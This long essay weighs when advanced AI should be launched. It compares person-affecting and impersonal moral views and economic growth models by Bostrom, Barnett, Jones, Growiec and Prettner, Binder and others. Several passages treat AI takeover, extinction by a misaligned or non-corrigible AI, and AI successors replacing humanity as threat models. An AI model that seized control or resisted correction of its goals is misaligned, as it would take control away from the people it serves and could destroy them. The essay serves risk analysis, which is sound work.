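Bostrom extended this reasoning to the rest of the reachable universe in 2003. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could support 10²³. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

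Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though the argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny part of that time, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future lasts a billion years and is equally good throughout, 1% of it is ten million years.

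By the same arithmetic, launching one year earlier would justify at most a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk. Under the crude count of living people's lives, each year justified an increase of about 0.8 percentage points, eight million times as much.

The impersonal case assumes that future lives would be worth living and that humanity would probably settle space if it survived. It implies that humanity should wait to launch advanced AI for as long as waiting lowers the total risk, even if everyone now alive dies before the launch. It doesn't support giving up advanced AI forever, because that could also waste most of the future, and waiting exposes humanity to other existential risks.

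### Why Bostrom now gives the opposite advice

Bostrom's 2026 advice seems to contradict this, but he had already described both positions in 2003. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for someone who wants to maximise total well-being. He added that for a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, extinction would cut about forty years from each of the six billion lives then in progress, a disaster roughly comparable to world poverty or disease.

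Bostrom added that some living people might survive to benefit from space settlement, perhaps after a breakthrough in life extension. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of such breakthroughs below about 1%. A person-affecting utilitarian should then want technology to arrive quickly and should weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. The 2026 timing models quantify that tradeoff. Bostrom now leaves the impersonal analysis for future work. The two papers disagree because they count different people, so the disagreement doesn't imply that he changed his mind about either argument.

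When readers of the forum version objected, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it might be one part of a more plausible view. One critic thought the paper was of little use because almost everybody cares whether humanity outlives them. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, and often leave future generations with large debts. He argued that his earlier, impersonal papers were even further from how governments behave.

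The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as the living are happy. If everyone became infertile but otherwise lived well, nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe. That seems right, and a presentist could reach the same verdict only by counting the distress of people who knew they were the last. Bostrom's comparison shows that governments give future people little weight, but he gives them no weight at all in his models.

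### What people's behaviour shows

Matthew Barnett thinks living people's concern for humanity's future is real but too weak to justify a long delay. His argument has four steps.

1. What people do with their money and votes is better evidence of what they value than what they say.
2. They spend heavily on health care and very little on preventing extinction. They also run up public debt, have fewer children and keep burning fossil fuels.
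3. So they care much more about themselves and their families than about the distant future of humanity.
4. A policy meant to serve living people should respect those priorities, and should therefore accept a small risk of extinction in return for large medical benefits.

Under the username MatthewJBar, he also cites surveys, quoting a finding by Schubert and colleagues that, when asked without further prompting, "participants do not find human extinction uniquely bad". Their study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), compared extinction with catastrophes that kill most people but allow recovery. But the researchers also found that more people judged extinction uniquely bad when asked to think about the long-term consequences, and that most did when told that survival would lead to a utopia, which is roughly what a successful launch is supposed to lead to.

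The spending figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Saving money for future generations has almost no effect on whether humanity survives, so people who spend it on a sick parent instead aren't showing indifference to extinction. The same method would suggest that people hardly mind ageing, because they spend very little on anti-ageing research. Barnett answers that much of ordinary medicine treats the diseases of old age, and that people would eagerly buy an effective anti-ageing drug. That is probably true, but people might also pay a lot to prevent extinction if they could buy something that worked.

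Even if Barnett is right about what people value, the fourth step still needs a moral premise. People also spend far more on their own countries than on foreigners, but the case for launching counts all eight billion lives equally. Someone who corrects for people's neglect of foreigners needs a reason not to correct for their neglect of future generations.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that nobody can predict the distant future. He observes that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, and that nobody would start a devastating war for benefits spread over a billion years. He is right that the effects of housing policy are hard to predict, but it is easy to predict that extinction would leave no people. It is harder to predict whether anyone else would take their place.

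### Whether AI successors could make up for human extinction

Barnett's other argument is that someone can accept the impersonal view and still oppose delay.

1. The argument of *Astronomical Waste* is about losing all future intelligent life, as might happen after a huge asteroid impact.
2. An AI that killed everyone would probably survive, build its own civilisation and settle space.
3. A total utilitarian counts well-being equally, whatever species or material it occurs in, and AIs may have well-being.
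4. So the clear loss would be the eight billion people killed, whose lives must be weighed against the lives that a delay would lose.

Barnett calls this outcome a "catastrophe of replacement" and agrees that it would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. He would gladly delay AI for a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not for ten years to lower it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die while waiting. At today's death rate it would be about 620 million, still far more than the 82 million expected lives that a one-point reduction would save. For someone who counts only the living, delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 points a year, so neither of his examples is a close call. He favors faster development because he thinks the risk is very low and that a delay would hardly reduce it.

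The second step is plausible, since an AI able to defeat humanity could probably maintain itself. The common objection to the third step is that AIs might have no experiences. Barnett quotes Bostrom's description of a universe left to such AIs as "a Disneyland without children". He replies that a sophisticated computer could reproduce anything special about biological material. If he is right, conscious AIs are possible, but the AI that replaced us might still not be conscious. Its planning and engineering could make it extremely capable even if it had no feelings.

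Barnett also expects economic pressure to produce AI agents with complex preferences, and points out that many arguments about AI risk already rely on that assumption. Whether such preferences would be enough to make the agents' lives matter depends on which theory of well-being is right, which is disputed. People who think that having preferences is enough can accept his claim more easily than people who think only conscious experience matters.

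A chance that AI lives would be valuable is not enough to get from the third premise to the fourth. The interests of the eight billion people now alive decide the matter only if a future run by AIs and a human one are almost exactly equal in expected value. Suppose the AI future could be expected to contain 99% as much well-being as the human one. The missing 1% of a future with 10²³ lives would be worth 10²¹ lives, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 100,000 years. If the AI future could be expected to be 1% better, a total utilitarian would have an equally strong reason to want humanity replaced.

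Barnett defends something close to equality by arguing that nobody has good evidence either way, and that favouring humans without it is a bias towards one's own species. But there is at least one reason to expect less from an AI that kills everyone, because it would have goals its makers did not intend, and most possible goals don't involve filling the universe with happy lives. It might build factories or create minds that suffer. Barnett replies that actual AIs would not have random goals, because people train them on human data. That is some reason for hope, but an AI willing to exterminate humanity would clearly have failed to learn something important from that data.

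He also compares replacement by AI with ordinary generational change, in which everyone now alive eventually dies and strangers take over. But parents pass on much of what they care about, and their children don't usually kill them. A person can want successors who share their values without thinking that human genes have any special importance. They could also reasonably welcome kind and happy AIs and still object to how those AIs gained power.

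Barnett's last reply is that, on the impersonal view, a delay matters only if it permanently changes the distant future. If AIs will eventually take over whatever people do, waiting only postpones the takeover. This would be a good objection to a pause during which nobody did any safety work. But if the extra time leads to an AI that lives alongside people instead of one that kills them, humanity's survival is the kind of permanent change Barnett asks for, although he doubts that delay would produce it.

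### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Someone who is unsure whether future people count could follow the view they find most convincing. They would then ignore future people entirely at 51% confidence in presentism but give them full weight at 49%. This approach also ignores how much is at stake according to the view they reject.

A more systematic method multiplies the stakes on each view by the probability that the view is true. Consider Barnett's ten-year delay that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If only living people count, the delay loses about 540 million lives on balance. On the impersonal view, not counting AI successors, it saves an expected 10²¹ lives. Someone who gave the impersonal view only a one-in-a-billion chance of being correct would still expect the delay to save a trillion lives on balance, and would have to accept the delay.

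This is how one view can dominate a person's decisions even if they hardly believe it. The result is suspicious, because someone can always propose a theory with larger stakes. A view that counts simulated minds would outweigh one that counts only biological people, since Bostrom's estimate for simulated minds is much higher. The method also assumes that a living person's death and a life that never begins can be measured in the same units, and Narveson would deny that the second is a loss at all.

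One way to limit this is to rescale the views so that the difference between the best and worst options is the same size on each. A view's influence then depends more on how confident we are in it than on how large its numbers are. Another way is to imagine a "moral parliament", in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. Bostrom used this image in his replies to readers, describing the person-affecting view as one possible caucus.

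The delegates might reach a compromise quite easily. They could agree to the eleven-year wait in Bostrom's basic timing model, which would reduce living people's life expectancy by a tenth but cut the risk at launch by about two-thirds. The impersonal delegates would gain a great deal. The others would keep most of what they wanted, and might ask for more spending on longevity medicine in return.

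The person-affecting delegates could also claim enormous stakes. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that living people who survived until space settlement might enjoy billions of subjective years with greatly expanded abilities. If those years kept their value, even a small chance of them would be worth an immense amount to each living person. The interests of the living would then be much harder to dismiss as negligible, although extinction would also destroy their chance of these benefits.

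People who give some weight to both views reach very different compromises. In a debate with Barnett, one forum member who cares mostly about the long-term future would accept up to 0.002 percentage points of extra existential risk to avoid a year's delay, ignoring other dangers that might arise during the wait. They thought ordinary moral opinion implied a limit of about 0.1 points, while Barnett thought it was closer to 1 point.

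These differences don't always affect the decision. If a year of safety work would lower the risk from 20% to 18%, waiting that year is justified at every one of these rates, including Barnett's. The moral disagreement begins to matter once another year would lower the risk by less than about one percentage point, either because safety work has slowed down or because the risk is already low.

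## What growth models say about tolerable extinction risk

Bostrom's models measure the benefits of AI mainly in years of life. Many defenders of AI also expect it to make people far richer, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones has calculated how much extinction risk that wealth would justify. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024; earlier version released as a working paper in November 2023), Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everybody. The planner counts people not yet born but discounts their well-being, a position somewhere between the person-affecting and impersonal views.

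### When to switch the AI off

In the simplest version, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and every year of running it carries the same chance *δ* of killing everyone. After *T* years, humanity has survived with probability e^(−*δT*), and consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once and holds consumption constant afterwards. The planner chooses *T* to maximise

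e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)) × *N*/*ρ*

Here *u* is the well-being a person gets from a year at a given level of consumption, *N* is the population and *ρ* is the discount rate. Being dead counts as zero well-being. *N* and *ρ* don't affect the choice, because they multiply gains and losses equally.

The planner should run the AI until

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

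*v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. To estimate it, Jones uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. For a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6.

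Suppose the AI raises growth to 10% a year and the yearly extinction risk is 1%. Another year of AI then makes people 10% richer, but it also brings a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times what they consume, an expected loss of 6%, so the planner keeps using the AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. The planner stops when *v* reaches 10.

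How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility over consumption, which is separate from the curvature over life-years in Bostrom's models. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people would have to become 55 times richer before *v* reached 10. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With a curvature of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. With a curvature of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, when the accumulated risk is 2%.

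If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never turns the AI on at any of these curvatures, because the first year's expected loss of 12% exceeds the 10% gain. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk is 1% but never uses the AI if it is 2%, so the model can't guide a decision until someone knows the yearly risk much more precisely.

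### Why even infinite wealth is worth little risk

In Jones's second model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adopting it carries a single immediate risk of killing everyone. The result is therefore a tolerable risk of the same kind as in Bostrom's go/no-go model. Without AI, the economy grows at 2% a year.

If the curvature over consumption is 2 and today's average US consumption counts as 1, a year at consumption *c* is worth 7 − 1/*c*. A year of life today is therefore worth 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and a death rate of 1% brings the total to 2%. Total well-being, per person now alive, is then

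- without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325
- with AI and 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The tolerable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI made everyone infinitely rich on the first day, total well-being would be 350 and the tolerable risk would still be only 7.1%. People in rich countries already have most of the well-being that consumption can provide, and ordinary growth would bring them much of the rest.

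The table gives Jones's tolerable risks for different curvatures. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate.

| Curvature over consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With a curvature of 1 or less, well-being can rise without limit, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers higher curvatures.

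New products may raise the ceiling over time. Tom Houlden (2024) passes on this objection from the economist Philip Trammell in a forum post that extends Jones's models and borrows the title *'The AI Dilemma'*. A thousand years ago, someone with unlimited wealth couldn't have bought modern medicines or electronics. If AI doubled the ceiling, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption would rise from 7% to about 54% (a new calculation from Jones's formula). Anyone who defends going ahead on economic grounds therefore has to argue that AI would give people new kinds of goods, because more of the existing ones would add little.

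Jones also points out that poorer people should be willing to accept more risk, since extra consumption improves their lives more. By his formula, someone who consumes half the US average would accept a 10% risk for the same increase in growth, about twice the average American's limit. Most people in the world consume even less than that, but the calculation applies to them only if they would share in the growth.

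### Why longer life changes the answer

Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. With a curvature of 2 and 10% growth, total well-being rises to 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, and the tolerable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Houlden shows that about 25 of those 29 percentage points would remain even if greater wealth were worth nothing.

Extra wealth can't make each year of life much better, but a longer life adds whole years, each worth nearly as much as the last. Jones says that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". The gain from longer life would be smaller if each additional year were worth progressively less, but his model reduces the value of later years only through the discount rate.

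Jones's planner counts the extra people who result from a lower death rate, as well as the longer lives of people now alive. If AI halves the death rate, the birth rate stays the same, so the population grows half a percentage point a year faster, forever. The effect of caring more about the future therefore depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI makes people infinitely rich but doesn't lengthen their lives, caring more about the future lowers the tolerable risk towards zero, as one would expect from *Astronomical Waste*. If AI also halves the death rate, caring more can instead raise the tolerable risk above 90%.

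In that example, Jones lowers the combined discount rate to 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. If well-being stays constant, the future is then worth eleven times as much with AI as without it, so the planner would accept a risk of about 1 − 1/11, or 91%.

Jones recognises that permanent population growth might explain this result, so he offers a case without it. If the same number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that. But this still assumes that the world has room for twice as many people. If it does, people could have more children instead, with no risk from AI. If it doesn't, longer lives would mean fewer births and about the same total number of years lived. Neither case gives someone who counts all future people equally a good reason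 to risk extinction for longer lives. The argument from mortality is much stronger for people already alive, because from their own point of view new people can't replace them.

### Ordinary growth and the option of a pause

Jones's simplest model assumes that growth stops when the AI is turned off. Houlden adds 2% growth in the years without AI and lets the extinction risk build up over time. In the case where these changes matter most, the best period for running AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner no longer turns the AI on. Part of the benefit attributed to AI in the original model was growth that people would have had without it.

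Houlden then considers a six-month pause for safety work. He assumes that AI would bring 30% growth with a 1% yearly extinction risk, and that the pause would cut this risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases the pause does more harm than good, because it postpones the growth. It helps only if curvature over consumption is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. With low curvature, the planner wants to run the AI for decades, and so benefits from the lower yearly risk for longer. The most helpful pause increases the discounted value of the future by about 3.3%, while harmful ones reduce it by around 0.4%.

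He also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original post, few cases justified any pause, although one justified a thirteen-year pause, which cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction saying that his code had picked choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in more cases. The old table is still in the post, but its conclusion that pauses are seldom justified is unreliable.

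### Why Growiec and Prettner accept far less risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a much lower limit. In their preferred case, which has a 3% discount rate and a curvature over consumption of 1.5, the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, even if success would raise growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but this is a slip, as the table and the later discussion show.)

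They think growth that fast would require an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. By a takeover they mean that AI makes the important decisions and people can no longer interfere, which could turn out well. It turns out badly if the AI is misaligned from the start, or if it is aligned at first but not corrigible, meaning that it can't correct its goals when they prove mistaken. They write the probability of doom as

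*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

where *p*₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, *p*₂ that it takes over, *p*₃ that it is misaligned, and *p*₄ that it is not corrigible. If each is 50%, the probability of doom is 19%. Doom here includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

In some of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, extinction comes quickly, because the AI is indifferent to people or pursues a measure of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as oxygen. In others it comes slowly, as pollution or other side effects of growth build up, or as people come to depend on an AI that one day stops working. In their preferred case, they find that a planner should accept AI that is certain to cause extinction only if the extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. With logarithmic utility, 42 years would be enough. They conclude that the planner should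 never build the AI if the risk rises steadily as people get richer, although their result doesn't rule out building it when the risk is too small for their computation to detect.

The planner refuses in such cases because he has almost nothing to gain. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum, at which life is worth no more than death. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks more like a number of dollars a year than a multiple of subsistence. With a curvature of 1.5, people at that level already have 99.5% of the well-being that consumption could give them, so even unlimited growth would add less than half a percent.

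It also means that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. At $40,000 a year, that is over $17 million for a single year of life. If the starting level is instead set so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%. With a curvature of 2, their limit is about 1 in 87,000, and the same change raises it to about 8%. With logarithmic utility, where the starting level matters much less, their limit of 45% is not far from Jones's 35%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the value of a year of life. (The recalculated limits are new and do not appear in either paper.)

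Growiec and Prettner could defend a very high value. They argue that humanity should be more averse to extinction than individuals are to their own deaths, because when one person dies, others can still have children. This is a good reason to give extinction extra weight, but a model should include that weight explicitly. The argument has no bearing on how much people gain from higher consumption.

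They also leave longer life out of their main calculations. If their 3% discount rate includes a 1% death rate, as Jones's 2% does, and AI halves that death rate, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 17%, even with their very high value of life. They accept that lower mortality would favour building AI, but warn that AI could also increase other dangers, for example by designing pathogens. So their low limit applies only to an AI that makes people richer without helping them live longer. For an AI that could do both, the tolerable risk depends mainly on how likely the medical benefits are.

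### Paying to reduce a risk worth taking

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments could justify large efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe without counting future generations, using the cost-benefit analysis they already apply to safety rules. They think the usual appeal to future generations would require people today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept.

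Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the next century carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident. The estimate may be too high for AI, because some existential catastrophes would leave most people alive but powerless.

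At $10 million per statistical life, cutting a 1% risk of death to 0.9% is worth $10,000 to each person, or more than $3 trillion across the United States. Shulman and Thornley conclude that, for people alive today, many of the measures available to governments would be worth their cost.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the same value of life to AI alone, assuming that somebody will build it. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3% from Covid-19, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

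How much to spend also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. When he varies the assumptions at random, the best level of spending averages above 8% of GDP, and most combinations justify at least 1%. Spending nothing is best mainly if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. But 1% of US GDP is close to $300 billion a year, while the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, according to a figure Growiec and Prettner quote.

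In Jones's main case, spending 15.8% of GDP to reduce the extinction risk lowers it only from 1% to about 0.67%. Both risks are well below the 4.9% that is tolerable in his earlier model for faster growth alone, at the same curvature of 2. Going ahead with AI would therefore be better than giving it up even at a 1% risk, and the planner should still spend the 15.8%. These results are consistent because the tolerable risk comes from comparing AI with no AI, while the spending comes from comparing a more dangerous AI with a safer one.

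Growiec and Prettner's results show the same thing more dramatically. With logarithmic utility, their planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% if the only alternative were having no AI. To remove a 10% risk, the same planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because consumption growing at 30% a year would return to its original level about seven years after an eightfold cut.

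## Whether advanced AI would lower total existential risk

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival may still want a superintelligence, even if longer lives and greater wealth matter little to them, because an aligned one could reduce other threats to humanity's existence. Bostrom expects it to help countries avoid war, counter new bioweapons and advise leaders on the likely results of their biggest decisions.

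1. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers could cause an existential catastrophe in any year.
2. An aligned superintelligence could end most of that danger.
3. So humanity may be more likely to survive if it launches a system with some chance of destroying it than if it keeps waiting for a safer one.

This argument does not depend on a person-affecting premise. Its test is also stricter, because *p* must now include a permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction.

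Some of these dangers, such as existing nuclear weapons, are state risks, while launching the AI is a transition risk. Bostrom introduced the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains why it matters for timing. People have a reason to escape a state risk as soon as they can. A transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or delay, because its size usually doesn't depend on how long the transition takes.

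### When to launch if only survival matters

Binder's 2021 model weighs the two kinds of risk against each other. It assumes that an aligned system would end all other danger and that a misaligned one would destroy humanity. If *h* is the yearly existential risk from everything except AI, and safety work lowers *p* at a rate *r*, then humanity's chance of surviving a launch after *t* years is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

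As in Bostrom's timing model, the best time to launch is when the gain from a little more waiting, *r* × *p*, has fallen to equal the loss, which is now *h* × (1 − *p*). That happens when

*p* = *h* / (*h* + *r*)

Suppose that *h* is 0.1% a year, *r* is 5% a year and *p* starts at 10%. The threshold is then 0.001/0.051, or about 2%, and *p* takes about 33 years to fall that far. Waiting that long raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to about 95%.

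For people now alive, Bostrom's mortality-based rule leads to the opposite conclusion. With the same starting risk and the same safety progress, it favours launching immediately, because its threshold is 32%, or 12% at today's actual death rate. The two formulas are almost identical, but their results differ because a person is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct. About 0.76% of people die each year, but others are born, so these deaths bring humanity no closer to extinction. Some two billion people would die of ordinary causes during the 33-year wait, and Binder's model gives their deaths no weight.

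Binder points out that even a very dangerous launch is better than never launching if the danger from other sources never falls below some fixed level, because humanity will then eventually succumb to it. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch. In the example, launching immediately at a 10% risk would be best if *r* were below 0.9% a year.

Nobody knows what *r* is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Gan's scenario relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of irreversibly losing control within eighteen months, but a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months. If the company could sustain that rate and other risks were 0.1%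 a year, Binder's reasoning would favour waiting only about three years, even with a starting risk of 75%. This estimate combines the two models and is not Gan's own. Whether survival requires waiting years or decades therefore depends heavily on *r*.

### How dangerous the world is without superintelligence

The other unknown is *h*, and the best-known estimates of it come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). McAleese (2022) uses them in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* to compare AI with other dangers.

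| Source of danger | Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

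Nuclear war ranks surprisingly low as an existential risk. Ord gives full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance of happening but only a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so he must think humanity would very probably recover. A war that killed billions would matter enormously to the people alive at the time, but preventing it is a much weaker reason to launch AI for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival.

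McAleese estimates that the state risks, mainly nuclear war and environmental damage, total about 0.003% a year. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On these figures, a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI by about 300 times as much as it increased the state risk. He calls his guesses very uncertain but thinks the gap is wide enough that the uncertainty hardly matters.

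He also says that humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk. This understates the risk, because 0.003% a year adds up to about 3% over a thousand years. By his own estimate, fifty years of alignment research would remove nearly all of the risk from AI, so the remaining 950 years of delay would bring almost no benefit.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, produced lower estimates than Ord's. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% from engineered pathogens and 0.55% from nuclear war. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave medians of 0.01% and 0.074%. These figures cover only extinction, and adding medians is crude, but the sums give a rough lower range for *h*.

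The next table applies Binder's rule to each set of estimates, assuming that *p* starts at 10% and *r* is 5% a year. The waiting times are new calculations.

| Danger from sources other than AI | Yearly risk | Launch when *p* reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: pathogens and nuclear war | 0.0011% | 0.02% | 122 years |
| Ord: state risks only | 0.003% | 0.06% | 102 years |
| Tournament experts: pathogens and nuclear war | 0.02% | 0.4% | 64 years |
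| Ord: everything except AI | 0.09% | 1.8% | 35 years |
| Five times Ord's total | 0.45% | 8.3% | 4 years |

Ord's total is about eighty times the superforecasters' figure, but using it shortens the wait by less than three-quarters. An immediate launch at a 10% risk would be justified only if other dangers exceeded 0.56% a year, or about 43% over a century. Someone who wants to launch AI soon to improve humanity's chances of survival therefore has to believe that the world is much more dangerous than even Ord thinks, that *p* is already low, or that further safety work will achieve very little.

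*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, reports an argument for a much higher figure from a conversation with Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of other civilisations, so something must almost always prevent life from spreading through space. If that obstacle, known as the Great Filter, lies ahead of humanity, we will probably fail to pass it. A rogue AI that colonised the universe would be visible, so AI is unlikely to be the filter. Amodei concludes that we should worry less about AI and more about dangers that might arrive before it.

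The Great Filter argument is too weak to settle when to deploy advanced AI. One commenter thought the most likely filter was the emergence of cells, which humanity has already passed. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and never leave their planet. Even if the filter lies ahead, the lack of evidence of alien civilizations doesn't show whether humanity will reach it in ten years or ten thousand, and the yearly risk depends on that.

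### Dangers that arrive with new inventions

Binder's rule holds *h* constant, but most of Ord's non-AI risk comes from technologies such as synthetic biology, which may grow much more dangerous as they improve. McAleese classes these as transition risks and estimates their combined chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century at about 8%. He thinks they provide the strongest argument for hurrying, because an aligned superintelligence could guide humanity safely through any technologies invented after it. If superintelligence came last, humanity would have to survive all the others without its help and then survive the launch of superintelligence.

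The order matters most if a dangerous invention is close. Suppose one will arrive in ten years with a 3% chance of destroying humanity, and AI is the only other danger. If *p*, the risk from launching AI, starts at 10% and falls by 5% a year, it would be about 6.1% just before the invention arrived. Launching then would give humanity a 93.9% chance of survival. Launching five years after the invention would give only 92.4%, because the extra safety work would not yet make up for the 3% risk. But if the launch could wait more than about 23 years from the start, humanity's chances would be better than if AI were launched just before the invention, despite the 3% risk, because continued safety work would have brought *p* below 3.2%.

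Whether delaying AI lowers total risk depends on how much a year's delay changes the risk from AI and the risk from everything else. McAleese is less helpful when he compares the totals, writing that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is more dangerous than everything else combined. If AI carried a 5% risk and everything else 8%, a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by a percentage point and raised the other risks only slightly. Later in the report he makes this yearly comparison himself, and concludes that an extra year's delay might well help even if nobody could slow the other technologies.

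There are also ways to change the order in which dangerous technologies arrive without speeding up AI. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If governments delayed risky work in biology along with AI, humanity could have more time for alignment research without facing an engineered pandemic first. McAleese admits that coordinating this may be difficult. It would require agreement on at least two technologies instead of one, and biology laboratories are cheaper and more widespread than the data centres used to train leading AI models.

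### Whether faster growth can make the world safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that halting technological growth isn't safe, because the world already has dangerous technology. They therefore object to models like Jones's, in which the planner can avoid all danger by turning the AI off. They argue that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Up to that rate, humanity can get richer and safer at the same time.

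Part of the reason is that growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 0.1% yearly risk before it can develop good defences. If the stage lasts a hundred years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the stage lasts fifty years and the total risk is about 4.9%.

Growth also makes people willing to pay more for safety, as in Jones's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare the result to a Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich enough to clean up. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains Aschenbrenner's earlier model in similar terms. Faster growth can raise annual risk but still lower total risk, because society becomes rich enough to "pivot hard to safety" sooner.

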